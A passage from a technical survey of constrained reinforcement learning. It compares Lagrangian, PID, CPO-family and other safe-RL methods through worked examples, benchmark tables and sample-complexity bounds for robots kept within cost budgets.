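The constant $c_r$ sets how fast the target tightens. Because the target tightens gradually, an untrained agent with a cost of 65 and a budget of 25 does not cause a sudden rise in the penalty. The method also estimates the disturbance, meaning all influences on the cost other than the multiplier, such as noise or newly learned ways to earn reward. It then adjusts the multiplier to cancel this estimate. The PID rule is a special case of the resulting formula.

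The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost exceeded the budget. DDPG and TD3 are off-policy algorithms, like SAC.

| Backbone | Car Push: plain | Car Push: PID | Car Push: ADRC | Racecar Goal: plain | Racecar Goal: PID | Racecar Goal: ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.5 | 62.4 | 42.2 | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| TRPO | 54.9 | 44.8 | 29.1 | 64.3 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| DDPG | 65.5 | 52.4 | 47.4 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
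| TD3 | 80.9 | 70.5 | 40.6 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 71.2 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in all eight comparisons, and PID beat the plain rule in seven, which supports the finding from CRAX. But ADRC's rate was only 3% to 42% lower than PID's, well short of the "up to 74%" in the abstract. That figure matches a single setting in a separate tuning test, where PPO's violation rate on Racecar Goal was 20.4% with ADRC and 79.3% with PID. The abstract's reductions of 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost match the same setting. When Zhang and colleagues increased one gain from 0.01 to 1, the violation rate rose from 20.4% to 70.0%, so ADRC still needs tuning. Even with ADRC, PPO was over the budget for more than 40% of training on both tasks.

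### A penalty that starts below the budget

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the gradual update with a multiplier computed afresh from each batch. The exact solution for a fixed policy would jump from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the budget, as in the max-min derivation. Their method, SDLA, adds a quadratic term that makes the response continuous. Between its lower and upper limits, the multiplier satisfies:

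$$\lambda = \beta\left(c + m(\lambda) - d\right)$$

Here $c$ is the average cost of the batch, and $m(\lambda)$ is an average of the same costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. The constant $\beta$, 0.1 in the experiments, sets how strongly the multiplier responds to these costs. If every episode costs 20 and the budget is 25, both averages are 20 and the multiplier is 0.1 × (20 + 20 − 25) = 1.5. When all episodes cost the same, the penalty begins at a cost of 12.5, half the budget.

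Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with PPO-Lagrangian on two robots that had to obey a speed limit. The share of updates over the budget fell from 38.7% to 6.7% for the four-legged Ant and from 41.7% to 13.0% for the two-legged Walker. Ant's final return was almost the same with both methods (3,200 and 3,206).

Part of this improvement could come from penalising cost earlier. A variant built to test this, with the same starting point for the penalty but without the adjustment for the batch's average cost, exceeded the budget in 24.8% of updates on Ant. The early start therefore probably explains some of the gain, but not most of it. SDLA's multiplier also changed about 11 times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so evidently cost can stay steady without a steady multiplier.

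The speed-limit experiments did not include a PID controller, but Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with published PID results on HASARD, a set of first-person video-game tasks. SDLA met the average budget in all 18 settings, while PID met it in nine and exceeded it by at most 5% in the rest.

### A separate multiplier for each state

All the methods above use a single multiplier for the whole task. A robot's costs then carry the same penalty in an open area as next to a cliff, which can make it too cautious in the open and too bold near the cliff. Some algorithms therefore train a network that outputs a different multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that using such a network makes oscillation worse. When the network raises the penalty near a hazard, it may also raise it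 in similar but safe states. Once the agent learns to avoid the hazard, the network gets little data from there and may stop outputting the penalty that kept the agent away.

Their solution trains the network by regression, fitting a computed target for each state instead of following the gradient of the Lagrangian. It also penalizes the square of the violation in the policy's objective. This penalty takes effect at once, while the multiplier is still adjusting. Stooke and colleagues had noted that such a quadratic penalty has a damping effect much like that of their proportional term.

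The quadratic penalty also fixes the worked example, which has only one multiplier. With $g = J_c(\pi) - d$ as the excess cost, the agent now maximises $J_r - \lambda g - \tfrac{\rho}{2}g^2$ whenever the cost is over the budget or the multiplier is large enough. If $\rho$ and the step size are both 0.002 and the agent can mix A and B in any proportion, the multiplier takes the values 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12, and the corresponding costs are 50, 50, 35 and 25. Both then stay constant, because the squared term makes the even mixture better than A or B alone. This stability is the appeal of methods that seek convergence of the last policy rather than the average one, such as the method in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026).

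Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that their multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and report that their SAC-based version beat existing methods on safety and return. The proof does not guarantee that the policies used before convergence are safe.

### Starting value and step size

The designer of a Lagrangian method must still choose settings such as the multiplier's starting value. If the multiplier in the worked example started at 1 instead of 0, the agent would use policy B for 18 rounds before the multiplier fell below 0.12. The agent would be safe throughout those rounds but would leave the whole budget unused. Ji and colleagues describe the same trade-off in deep reinforcement learning, where a high starting value makes exploration safer but can interfere with the task. *SHAPO* (2026) found that the starting value also affects the balance of return and cost under PID control.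 Common starting values vary widely: Tomilin and colleagues used 0, Spoor and colleagues used 1, and the example code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a software library, uses 0.001.

The advice on step size seems contradictory. Ji and colleagues warn that a high value causes excessive oscillation, and *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that an oscillating multiplier disturbed the learning curves. Stooke and colleagues found that raising the step size made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they disappeared, as the spring equation predicts. These sources may be describing different oscillations. At a very high step size, Stooke and colleagues' cost was steady, but the multiplier reacted to noise in each batch, so the penalty swung from almost absent to outweighing nearly everything else in the objective. This left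 the agent little chance to learn the task, and its return fell.

The CRAX results are similar on one task. When Tomilin and colleagues raised PPO-Lagrangian's step size tenfold on the easiest Reach task, the return fell from 56.8 to 40.6 and the cost rose from 24.0 to 28.3. On the easiest Push task, the return was highest at an intermediate step size and the cost barely changed. Each result is an average of only three runs. Step sizes from different papers also may not be directly comparable. The value of 3 in CRAX multiplies the excess cost per step, so for an episode of 1,000 steps it corresponds to 0.003 in the update rule above.

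The scale of the reward matters too, as it does for a fixed penalty. If all rewards are ten times larger, the multiplier must rise much further, and the agent violates the constraint for longer. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 gives the two equal influence. When they multiplied the rewards on the Point Goal task by 0.1, 1 and 10, the learning curves differed greatly without the correction and were nearly identical with it. Spoor and colleagues used this correction in all their runs and still found that the best constant multiplier varied greatly between tasks.

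## Do policy updates that respect the constraint keep training safe?

A Lagrangian multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded its budget. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead predicts the cost of the next policy and chooses an update that keeps the predicted cost within the budget. Whether training is safe then depends on how accurate the predictions are.

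### One CPO update

CPO runs the current policy $\pi_k$ for a batch of episodes. From these it estimates the average cost $J_c(\pi_k)$ and the reward and cost advantages of each action, $A_r$ and $A_c$. Ideally, the next policy would solve:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[A_r(s,a)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\right]\le\delta$$

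The states in these averages come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. The first condition limits the predicted cost, and the second is TRPO's trust region.

A network has too many weights for an exact solution, so CPO approximates. It treats return and cost as linear in the change of weights, $x$, and the divergence as quadratic:

$$\max_{x}\; g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x \le \delta$$

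The gradients $g$ and $b$ give the effect of each weight on return and cost, $c = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess, and $H$ describes how quickly the policy changes. The solution needs only two unknown multipliers, $\lambda$ for the trust region and $\nu$ for the budget:

$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,H^{-1}\left(g - \nu b\right)$$

The multiplier $\nu$ penalizes cost. CPO computes it from scratch at every update, so it carries nothing over from past violations and cannot lag the way a Lagrangian multiplier does.

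Suppose a policy has only two weights, with $g = (3, 4)$, $b = (0, 10)$ and a trust region that is a circle of radius 1. The second weight raises both return and cost, while the first raises only return. With a budget of 25, the update depends on the current cost as follows:

| Current cost | Update | Predicted cost | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (0.60, 0.80) | 23 | +5.0 |
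| 21 | (0.92, 0.40) | 25 | +4.4 |
| 29 | (0.92, −0.40) | 25 | +1.2 |
| 40 | (0, −1) | 30 | −4.0 |

When the policy's cost before the update is 15, the budget of 25 has no effect and CPO's update is the same as TRPO's. At 21 and 29, CPO gives up some return so that the predicted cost after the update is exactly 25. At 40, no policy in the trust region has a predicted cost as low as 25, so CPO takes a recovery step, which lowers cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.

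Finally, a line search shortens the step until the new policy meets the conditions on the sampled data. This corrects errors from the linear approximation, but because the data come from the old policy, the line search cannot detect when the new policy leads the robot into areas the old one rarely visited.

### How large a violation the theory allows

Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that would never violate the constraint as long as the initial policy is safe. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the old policy, and with a discount factor near 1 the penalty is so steep that the steps could be very small. CPO replaces the penalty with a fixed trust region, which allows larger steps but gives a weaker guarantee:

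$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The bound assumes CPO solves the ideal problem exactly, with true averages rather than samples. It also assumes the problem has a solution, so it does not cover recovery steps.

With typical settings the bound is very loose. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) runs CPO with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which makes the last term about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. If an unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules nothing out once $\epsilon_c$ exceeds 0.07. This happens if the new policy's actions add more than 0.07 to the expected future cost in even one state.

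### The 2017 and 2019 results

The evidence for CPO in 2017 was mainly experimental. Achiam and colleagues trained a point robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid on tasks such as running in a circle within a safe area or collecting apples while avoiding bombs. They used five runs for the point robot and ten for the others, and compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust-region updates. CPO's cost went almost directly to the limit and stayed near it. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In the four-legged circle task, its cost jumped after about 350 updates, when the robot learned to run and the Lagrange multiplier was still too low for the new behaviour.

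In Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym tests two years later, by contrast, CPO was well over the budget, which they attributed to approximation errors.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured. In all but one of the 2017 tasks, CPO constrained a stricter, "shaped" cost, which is also the cost reported in the main results. The shaped cost is the cost of being in an unsafe state now plus a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering one soon. An agent that meets a limit on the shaped cost therefore meets the same limit on the real cost with a margin. Achiam and colleagues also found that CPO nearly satisfied the real constraint without shaping, though shaping generally improved compliance.

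The agents also differed in how safe they were at the start. The four-legged robot in the circle task was approximately safe until it learned to run. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, the untrained policy already exceeds the budget, as Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. CPO's guarantee assumes that a feasible update exists, and an agent that starts far over the budget may first need many recovery steps.

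A plausible explanation for the rest is approximation error, which has several sources. CPO estimates the current cost from only a few episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the average of 20 episodes is typically off by about 7. CPO also estimates gradients from samples, treats cost as linear and uses states visited by the old policy. When the constraint binds, the update targets a cost exactly at the budget, so even a small error can put the next policy over it.

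Random errors, however, would produce about as many policies below the budget as above it, so the average cost would stay near 25. An excess as large as the one in 2019 requires errors that mostly go in one direction, or recovery steps that repeatedly fail. The published averages are not enough to determine which happened.

Later results suggest that CPO does not inherently exceed the cost budget. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, its average cost late in training was slightly above the budget of 25 on Point Goal (26.9) and Car Goal (27.4), below it on two speed-limit tasks (19.6 and 18.3), and above it on Car Button (33.3). These tests used different software and left out the box-pushing tasks and the four-legged Doggo, so it is unclear whether the implementation or the choice of tasks explains the difference from the earlier results.

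### What the successors change

Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) splits CPO's update into two steps. It first takes an ordinary TRPO step for reward, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the budget. In the two-weight example with a current cost of 21, the first step is (0.60, 0.80) and the projection changes it to (0.60, 0.40). The predicted gain in return is 3.4, lower than CPO's 4.4 because PCPO does not use the room that the projection frees in the trust region. From a cost of 40, the projection would go to (0.60, −1.50), outside the trust region, where the linear prediction is less reliable.

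CUP also projects its updates, but it replaces CPO's estimates of return and cost with ones based on more general performance bounds. FOCOPS addresses almost the same problem as CPO. Wagner and colleagues explain that it first solves the problem over all possible policies and then fits the network to the solution. This requires only first derivatives, so FOCOPS avoids the compute-intensive calculations with $H$. The fitting step adds a source of error because the network may not be able to match the ideal policy.

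P3O drops the separate optimisation problem and subtracts a penalty from PPO's objective only when the predicted cost is above the budget. As with the penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a large enough coefficient gives the same solution as the constrained problem. Belouadah and colleagues point out that a large coefficient also amplifies errors in the estimated gradient.

C-TRPO changes how the trust region measures distance:

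$$D_C(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) + \beta\,D_\phi(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

The added term $D_\phi$ is a barrier that becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set. When the policy's cost is near the budget, the trust region shrinks in the direction of higher cost but stays wide in other directions, so in theory it contains only safe policies. In practice, C-TRPO must estimate the barrier term from cost advantages, much as CPO estimates its constraint. If the policy becomes unsafe anyway, C-TRPO takes recovery steps that ignore reward.

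CSPO, the method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, returns to a Lagrangian multiplier but adds an immediate correction when the cost is too high:

$$\lambda_{\text{effective}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{\|\nabla J_c\|^2}$$

The length of the cost gradient, $\|\nabla J_c\|$, measures how strongly cost responds to a change in the weights. Suppose the cost is 10 above the budget and $\alpha = 0.3$. The correction adds 0.12 to the multiplier if the gradient has length 5, but only 0.0012 if it has length 50. With the longer gradient, a small change in the weights is enough, and a larger change would overshoot.

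Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. These are the returns on the navigation tasks over the last fifth of training, with average costs in brackets:

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 22.6 (26.9) | 19.3 (24.8) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| Car Goal | 26.7 (27.4) | 23.1 (28.3) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.1 (24.0) |
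| Point Button | 7.0 (25.0) | 6.5 (28.9) | 9.1 (24.1) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| Car Button | 0.9 (33.3) | 0.7 (34.8) | 0.5 (25.8) | 0.7 (23.4) |

C-TRPO exceeded the budget on three of the four tasks, although its trust region should contain only safe policies. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no guarantee for any single update, came closer to the budget than either trust-region method on Car Button. CSPO was the only one of the four methods to meet the budget every time. On the speed-limit task for the HalfCheetah robot, however, FOCOPS earned more reward than CSPO (2,871 versus 2,008), and both were within the budget.

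CSPO still violated the constraint during training, but less often than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks. On Point Goal, its average cost exceeded the budget 66 times, compared with 112 for PPO-Lagrangian, and returned to the budget in about three rounds of training instead of seven. On Point Button, CSPO had more violations than PPO-Lagrangian (104 against 83). Belouadah and colleagues left CPO out of this count. They also used a different $\alpha$ for navigation than for the speed-limit tasks, so part of CSPO's advantage may come from tuning.

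### Budgets of zero

With a budget of zero, CPO cannot accept any expected cost in exchange for higher return. Any policy with some risk of an unsafe step exceeds the budget, so CPO spends much of training in recovery.

Wagner and colleagues show with a small example how this can permanently reduce return. An agent can enter a second state, where it earns a reward but must choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The best policy always enters and always acts safely. An untrained policy sometimes chooses the unsafe action, so entering more often would raise its expected cost. CPO's updates therefore never make entering more likely. If the untrained agent enters 10% of the time, the final policy earns at most 10% of the best return.

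Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest predicted cost reduction in the trust region. They set this share to 75%; at 100%, the method would reproduce CPO. In the two-weight example with a cost of 40, the ideal SB-TRPO update lowers the predicted cost to 32.5 instead of 30 and loses 1.0 of return instead of 4.0. They prove that, in problems with a finite number of states, repeated ideal updates approach the lowest possible cost and the best return available at that cost.

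They trained each method for 20 million steps in five runs. As before, safe reward counts an episode's return as zero if any step is unsafe.

| Task | Method | Safe episodes | Safe reward | Return | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Car Circle | PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 22 |
| Car Circle | SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.28 |
| Point Goal | CPO | 86% | −1.3 | −1.5 | 9.3 |
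| Point Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 42 |
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18 |

On Car Circle and Point Goal, CPO was at least as safe as PPO-Lagrangian and SB-TRPO but earned little or no return. PPO-Lagrangian earned much more than CPO but was safe less often. With a budget of zero, its multiplier can only rise because cost is never below the budget, so the result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. SB-TRPO matched CPO's safety on Car Circle with almost eight times the return, but on Point Goal nearly a third of its episodes still contained an unsafe step.

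The angles between CPO's updates and the reward gradient support the explanation that recovery steps were the cause. On Car Circle, most of these angles were around 90 degrees or more, so those updates left return unchanged or lowered it. SB-TRPO's angles were mostly 60 to 70 degrees. CPO can still succeed with a budget of zero. On a speed-limit task for the one-legged Hopper robot, CPO and SB-TRPO were both safe in every episode, with returns of 880 and 860 respectively.

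Wagner and colleagues raised the older methods' budget to 15, but this did not solve the problem. On the easier tasks, the methods became much less safe, with little gain in return. On the harder tasks, return rose modestly and safety fell.

### Limiting bad episodes as well as the average

CPO limits only the average cost. To reduce the number of bad episodes as well, Gao and colleagues add a safety margin to the constraint in their method, EVO:

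$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right] + q \le d$$

They calculate the margin $q$ by fitting a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, to the episodes with the highest cost. In theory, a margin at least as large as the error term in CPO's bound keeps the expected cost of every new policy within the budget. But with the settings above, that term exceeds 25 once $\epsilon_c$ passes 0.018, so a margin that covered the worst case would use up the whole budget.

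*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) chooses the type of each policy update by comparing the distribution of recent episode costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. If the two are close enough, CPO takes a step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes a recovery step. The comparison treats all episodes over the budget as equally bad, so the method doesn't have to model how severe the worst ones are.

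Chemingui and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps in six runs, with a budget of 25. The table gives the share of episodes within the budget during the last fifth of training, with the average return of those episodes in brackets.

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 25.8% (19.2) | 98.8% (3.7) | 98.7% (9.8) |
| Car Goal | 25.7% (22.9) | 99.7% (3.2) | 99.8% (12.7) |
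| Point Circle | 77.5% (47.2) | 99.0% (44.3) | 99.2% (46.2) |
| Car Circle | 57.8% (18.2) | 99.5% (15.6) | 99.7% (16.8) |

SteinGate greatly reduced the number of episodes over the budget. Relative to CPO, this lowered return by only 2% and 8% on the circle tasks, but by about half on the goal tasks. The comparison is uneven, however. Between zero and the budget, SteinGate's default reference distribution has a mean of about 29% of the budget, or 7 units of cost, whereas CPO's average cost could be as high as 25. A fairer test would also include CPO with a much smaller budget, to show whether SteinGate does better than a stricter limit alone.

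The later comparison also got different results for EVO than its designers did. Gao and colleagues described EVO's performance as comparable to CPO's. The later comparison used their public code, with the same budget and the same numbers of steps and runs, but EVO earned less than a fifth of CPO's return on both goal tasks. Like the tests of CSPO and SB-TRPO, both comparisons were run by the designers of the method that did best in them.

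### When reward and safety pull in opposite directions

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, usually avoid separate recovery steps by pursuing return and safety in the same update. Their method, cone-constrained policy optimization (CCPO), learns to predict how likely and how soon the current policy will become unsafe. It then computes one update direction that raises return and another that lowers this risk. If the two conflict, CCPO removes the part of each that opposes the other and adds what remains with positive weights.

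For example, let the reward direction be (1, 0) and the safety direction (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which improves safety but not reward. Removing from each direction the part that opposes the other leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and any sum of these with positive weights improves both reward and safety. Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, each such update raises return and lowers risk. This does not guarantee safety during training, because a policy can remain unsafe for many updates while its risk falls.

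They tested CCPO on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs per method. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation in the last tenth of training, with returns in brackets:

| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 50.2% (22.4) | 46.5% (19.3) | 17.4% (6.8) | 4.9% (23.7) |
| Car Goal | 46.9% (12.7) | 48.5% (25.8) | 12.6% (7.8) | 0.5% (28.6) |
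| Doggo Goal | 4.8% (25.7) | 3.3% (21.9) | 1.8% (18.2) | 0.3% (25.1) |
| Racecar Goal | 26.1% (17.7) | 17.6% (3.3) | 7.3% (0.6) | 4.5% (13.9) |

CCPO had the lowest violation rate of these methods on every task, without losing half of CPO's return on the goal tasks as SteinGate did. If the rate counts episodes above a cost limit, a policy whose average cost is at that limit should have a rate of about 50%, as CPO does. CCPO keeps reducing risk rather than allowing cost up to a limit, so part of its advantage comes from its stricter goal.

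The size of CCPO's lead in return also depends on how well the other methods performed. CPO earned 12.7 on Car Goal in these tests but 26.7 in Belouadah and colleagues' tests, on a task of the same name. Against the higher figure, CCPO's lead over CPO would shrink from 15.9 to 1.9.

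## Does a constraint make learning slower?

A constrained agent has to learn which actions bring cost as well as which bring reward, so it might need more environment steps than an unconstrained one. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, theorists have largely worked out how many more, and the number depends on whether the learned policy may exceed the cost budget slightly or not at all. No comparable result exists for the neural-network agents in robot benchmarks, and in experiments constraints have sometimes slowed learning and sometimes helped it.

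### How many episodes a finite problem takes

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that learns online, which means that it has to reach a state before it can try anything there. They prove that their algorithm very probably finds a good policy within the following numbers of episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms:

$$K_{\text{relaxed}} \approx \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad K_{\text{strict}} \approx \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

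Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. The reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. The error $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the learned policy's return may fall short of the best return within the budget. In the relaxed case, its expected cost may also exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$. In the strict case, it may not exceed the budget at all. The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the margin by which the safest possible policy meets the budget:

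$$\zeta = \max_{\pi}\left(d - J_c(\pi)\right)$$

If small violations are acceptable, the number of samples needed has the same order as the proven minimum for problems without a constraint, so the constraint adds at most a constant or logarithmic factor in the worst case. If no violation is allowed, the number is larger by a factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$. With a horizon of 100, this factor is 100 if the safest policy stays 10 below the budget and 10,000 if it stays 1 below.

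Since cost cannot be negative, the margin is never larger than the budget. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, the factor would be at least $(1{,}000/25)^2 = 1{,}600$. With a budget of zero there is no margin, and the strict bound no longer applies.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, had found the same pattern in an easier setting. Their agent has a simulator that returns the outcome of any action in any state, so it never has to travel to a state to learn about it. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on their result in the strict case by more than logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues point out that this limit also holds for online agents, because a simulator can generate every episode that an online agent could experience. The strict requirement is therefore harder to meet whatever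 algorithm is used.

However, the limit describes the worst case, and ordinary tasks can be much easier. Vaswani and colleagues prove the limit with problems constructed so that the agent must detect a slight change in a single transition probability.

### Why a small margin is expensive

An agent estimates a policy's cost from a limited number of episodes, so it never knows the cost exactly. To be sure of meeting the budget $d$, it can aim for a slightly lower one, $d - \Delta$, and learn accurately enough that the policy exceeds this lower budget by at most $\Delta$. However, aiming for a lower budget reduces the return.

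One way to reach the lower budget is to take the best policy and replace it with the safest one in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes. The safest policy costs $\zeta$ less than the budget, so this lowers the average cost by $\Delta$. An episode's return is at most $H$, so the loss is at most $H\Delta/\zeta$. To keep the loss down to $\varepsilon$, the agent needs

$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{H}$$

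This is the accuracy with which it must now learn. Putting $\Delta$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in the relaxed bound gives the strict one:

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\Delta^2} = \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

For example, suppose the horizon is 100, the best policy earns a return of 100 per episode, and the safest earns 0. If the margin is 10, the agent has to run the safest policy in 5% of episodes to lower its average cost by 0.5, which reduces its average return by 5. If the margin is 1, it has to run the safest policy in half of all episodes, which reduces its average return by 50. To get the loss back down to 5, the agent has to estimate costs ten times as accurately, which takes about 100 times as many episodes.

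The guarantee in the strict case covers the policy that the algorithm returns, which is a mixture that randomly picks one of the policies used during training for each episode. Its expected cost therefore equals the average over training, so that average is within the budget too. Individual policies can still exceed the budget, because Liu and colleagues' algorithm deliberately underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried so that it will explore them. The guarantee therefore limits the weak sum of violations described earlier, but not the strong sum.

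Requiring every training episode to have an expected cost within the budget is harder still. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the total shortfall in return over $K$ episodes is at least of order $\sqrt{K}/\zeta$. The average shortfall per episode shrinks as $1/(\zeta\sqrt{K})$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(\zeta\varepsilon)^2$ episodes. The dependence on the margin $\zeta$ is the same as before. A second term, $1/(m\zeta)$, depends on the margin $m$ of the known safe policy the agent starts from. If that policy is only just within the budget, the agent can rarely try anything else.

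### From finite problems to neural networks

These bounds do not apply directly to a robot controlled by a neural network. The robot's positions and speeds vary continuously, so the number of states $S$ is infinite. The algorithms in the proofs also count how often they have tried each action in each state and compute the best policy for their current estimates, whereas PPO does neither. Even for small problems, the formulas are better for comparing requirements than for predicting training times. With 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 100 and an error of 5, the relaxed bound without its constants is 16 million episodes, or 1.6 billion environment steps.

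Theorists have partly closed this gap by describing states through features. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in a known set of features. Their bounds depend on the square of the number of features instead of the number of states and actions. The bound for the strict case is still larger by a factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$, where $H$ is now $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon of a discounted problem. Their agent also has a simulator, and someone has to supply the features.

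*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that learns its features and can handle continuous states, but makes slower progress. The bounds on its average shortfall and violation shrink as $K^{-1/4}$ over $K$ rounds, so a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many episodes in the finite case. With a horizon of 100, each round takes 201 episodes, and the bounds leave out the return and constraint cost of the auxiliary episodes used to learn the features. The bounds also grow with the number of actions, which rules out continuous controls. Nobody has yet proved how good such a bound could be.

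*Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves that, with neural networks, the average violation shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, down to a floor that more data does not lower. The floor depends on how well the networks can represent the policy and its value, and nobody knows how high it is for a robot task. The proof treats the critic network as nearly linear in its weights.

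The strict case becomes harder still when there are several constraints. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives upper bounds on the number of samples needed. They grow in proportion to the number of constraints in the relaxed case and to its cube in the strict case. Going from one constraint to three would multiply the relaxed bound by 3 and the strict bound by 27, but because these are upper bounds, the real increase may be smaller.

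### A robot hand with a boundary

In an early experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar, 2023) compared learning speed with and without a constraint on a difficult task. A simulated robot hand with 24 joints was trained to pick up a ball from a table and carry it to a goal. The constraint was that, until it reached the ball, the hand should stay inside a cylinder around the straight line from its starting point to the ball. Each step outside counted as 0.01 toward a limit of 0.25 per episode, which allows about 25 such steps if one ignores discounting.

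They trained the hand with CPO, with unconstrained TRPO and with TRPO plus a fixed penalty, for three cylinder widths. CPO had the fewest violations at every width, during training and in 500 test episodes afterwards. All the trained policies succeeded in at least 95% of attempts.

The paper is inconsistent about learning speed. The abstract states that training with the constraint took "a similar number of samples" to master the skill, but the results section reports "lower sample efficiency" for CPO at all three widths and calls this a small trade-off. The most natural reading seems to be that the delay was short compared with the whole of training, which would make the two statements compatible, but the paper doesn't give the number of steps for either method. The abstract also reports that the constrained hand learned to move towards the ball sooner, so the constraint may have sped up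 the first part of the task while slowing learning of the full task.

Stricter constraints had a clearer effect. Jain and colleagues varied three settings of CPO:

| Change | Values tried | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower cylinder | Radius 0.15, 0.05 and 0.03 | Many more samples at the smallest radius |
| Lower budget | 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 | Slower as the budget fell |
| Higher cost per violation, with the budget raised in proportion | Up to a cost of 10 and a budget of 250 | Slower as the cost rose |

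The first two results agree with the theory, at least in direction, since a narrower cylinder and a lower budget both leave less margin. The third slowdown must have come from the algorithm rather than the constraint, because multiplying the cost and the budget by the same number leaves the same policies within the limit. Perhaps the algorithm slowed down because its cost critic had to learn much larger values. Some of the time that a constrained agent loses may therefore come from the scale of the costs, and a designer could avoid that loss.

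A constraint can also make part of the task impossible to learn. The cylinder originally ended exactly at the hand's starting point and at the ball, and with this tight limit the hand never learned to grasp. Jain and colleagues had to extend the cylinder by a tenth of its length at each end.

All the policies began by imitating 25 human demonstrations, so none of these agents had to learn the task from scratch. A constraint might slow learning more for an agent without demonstrations, because it would have to explore more.

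### Speed and violations in CRAX

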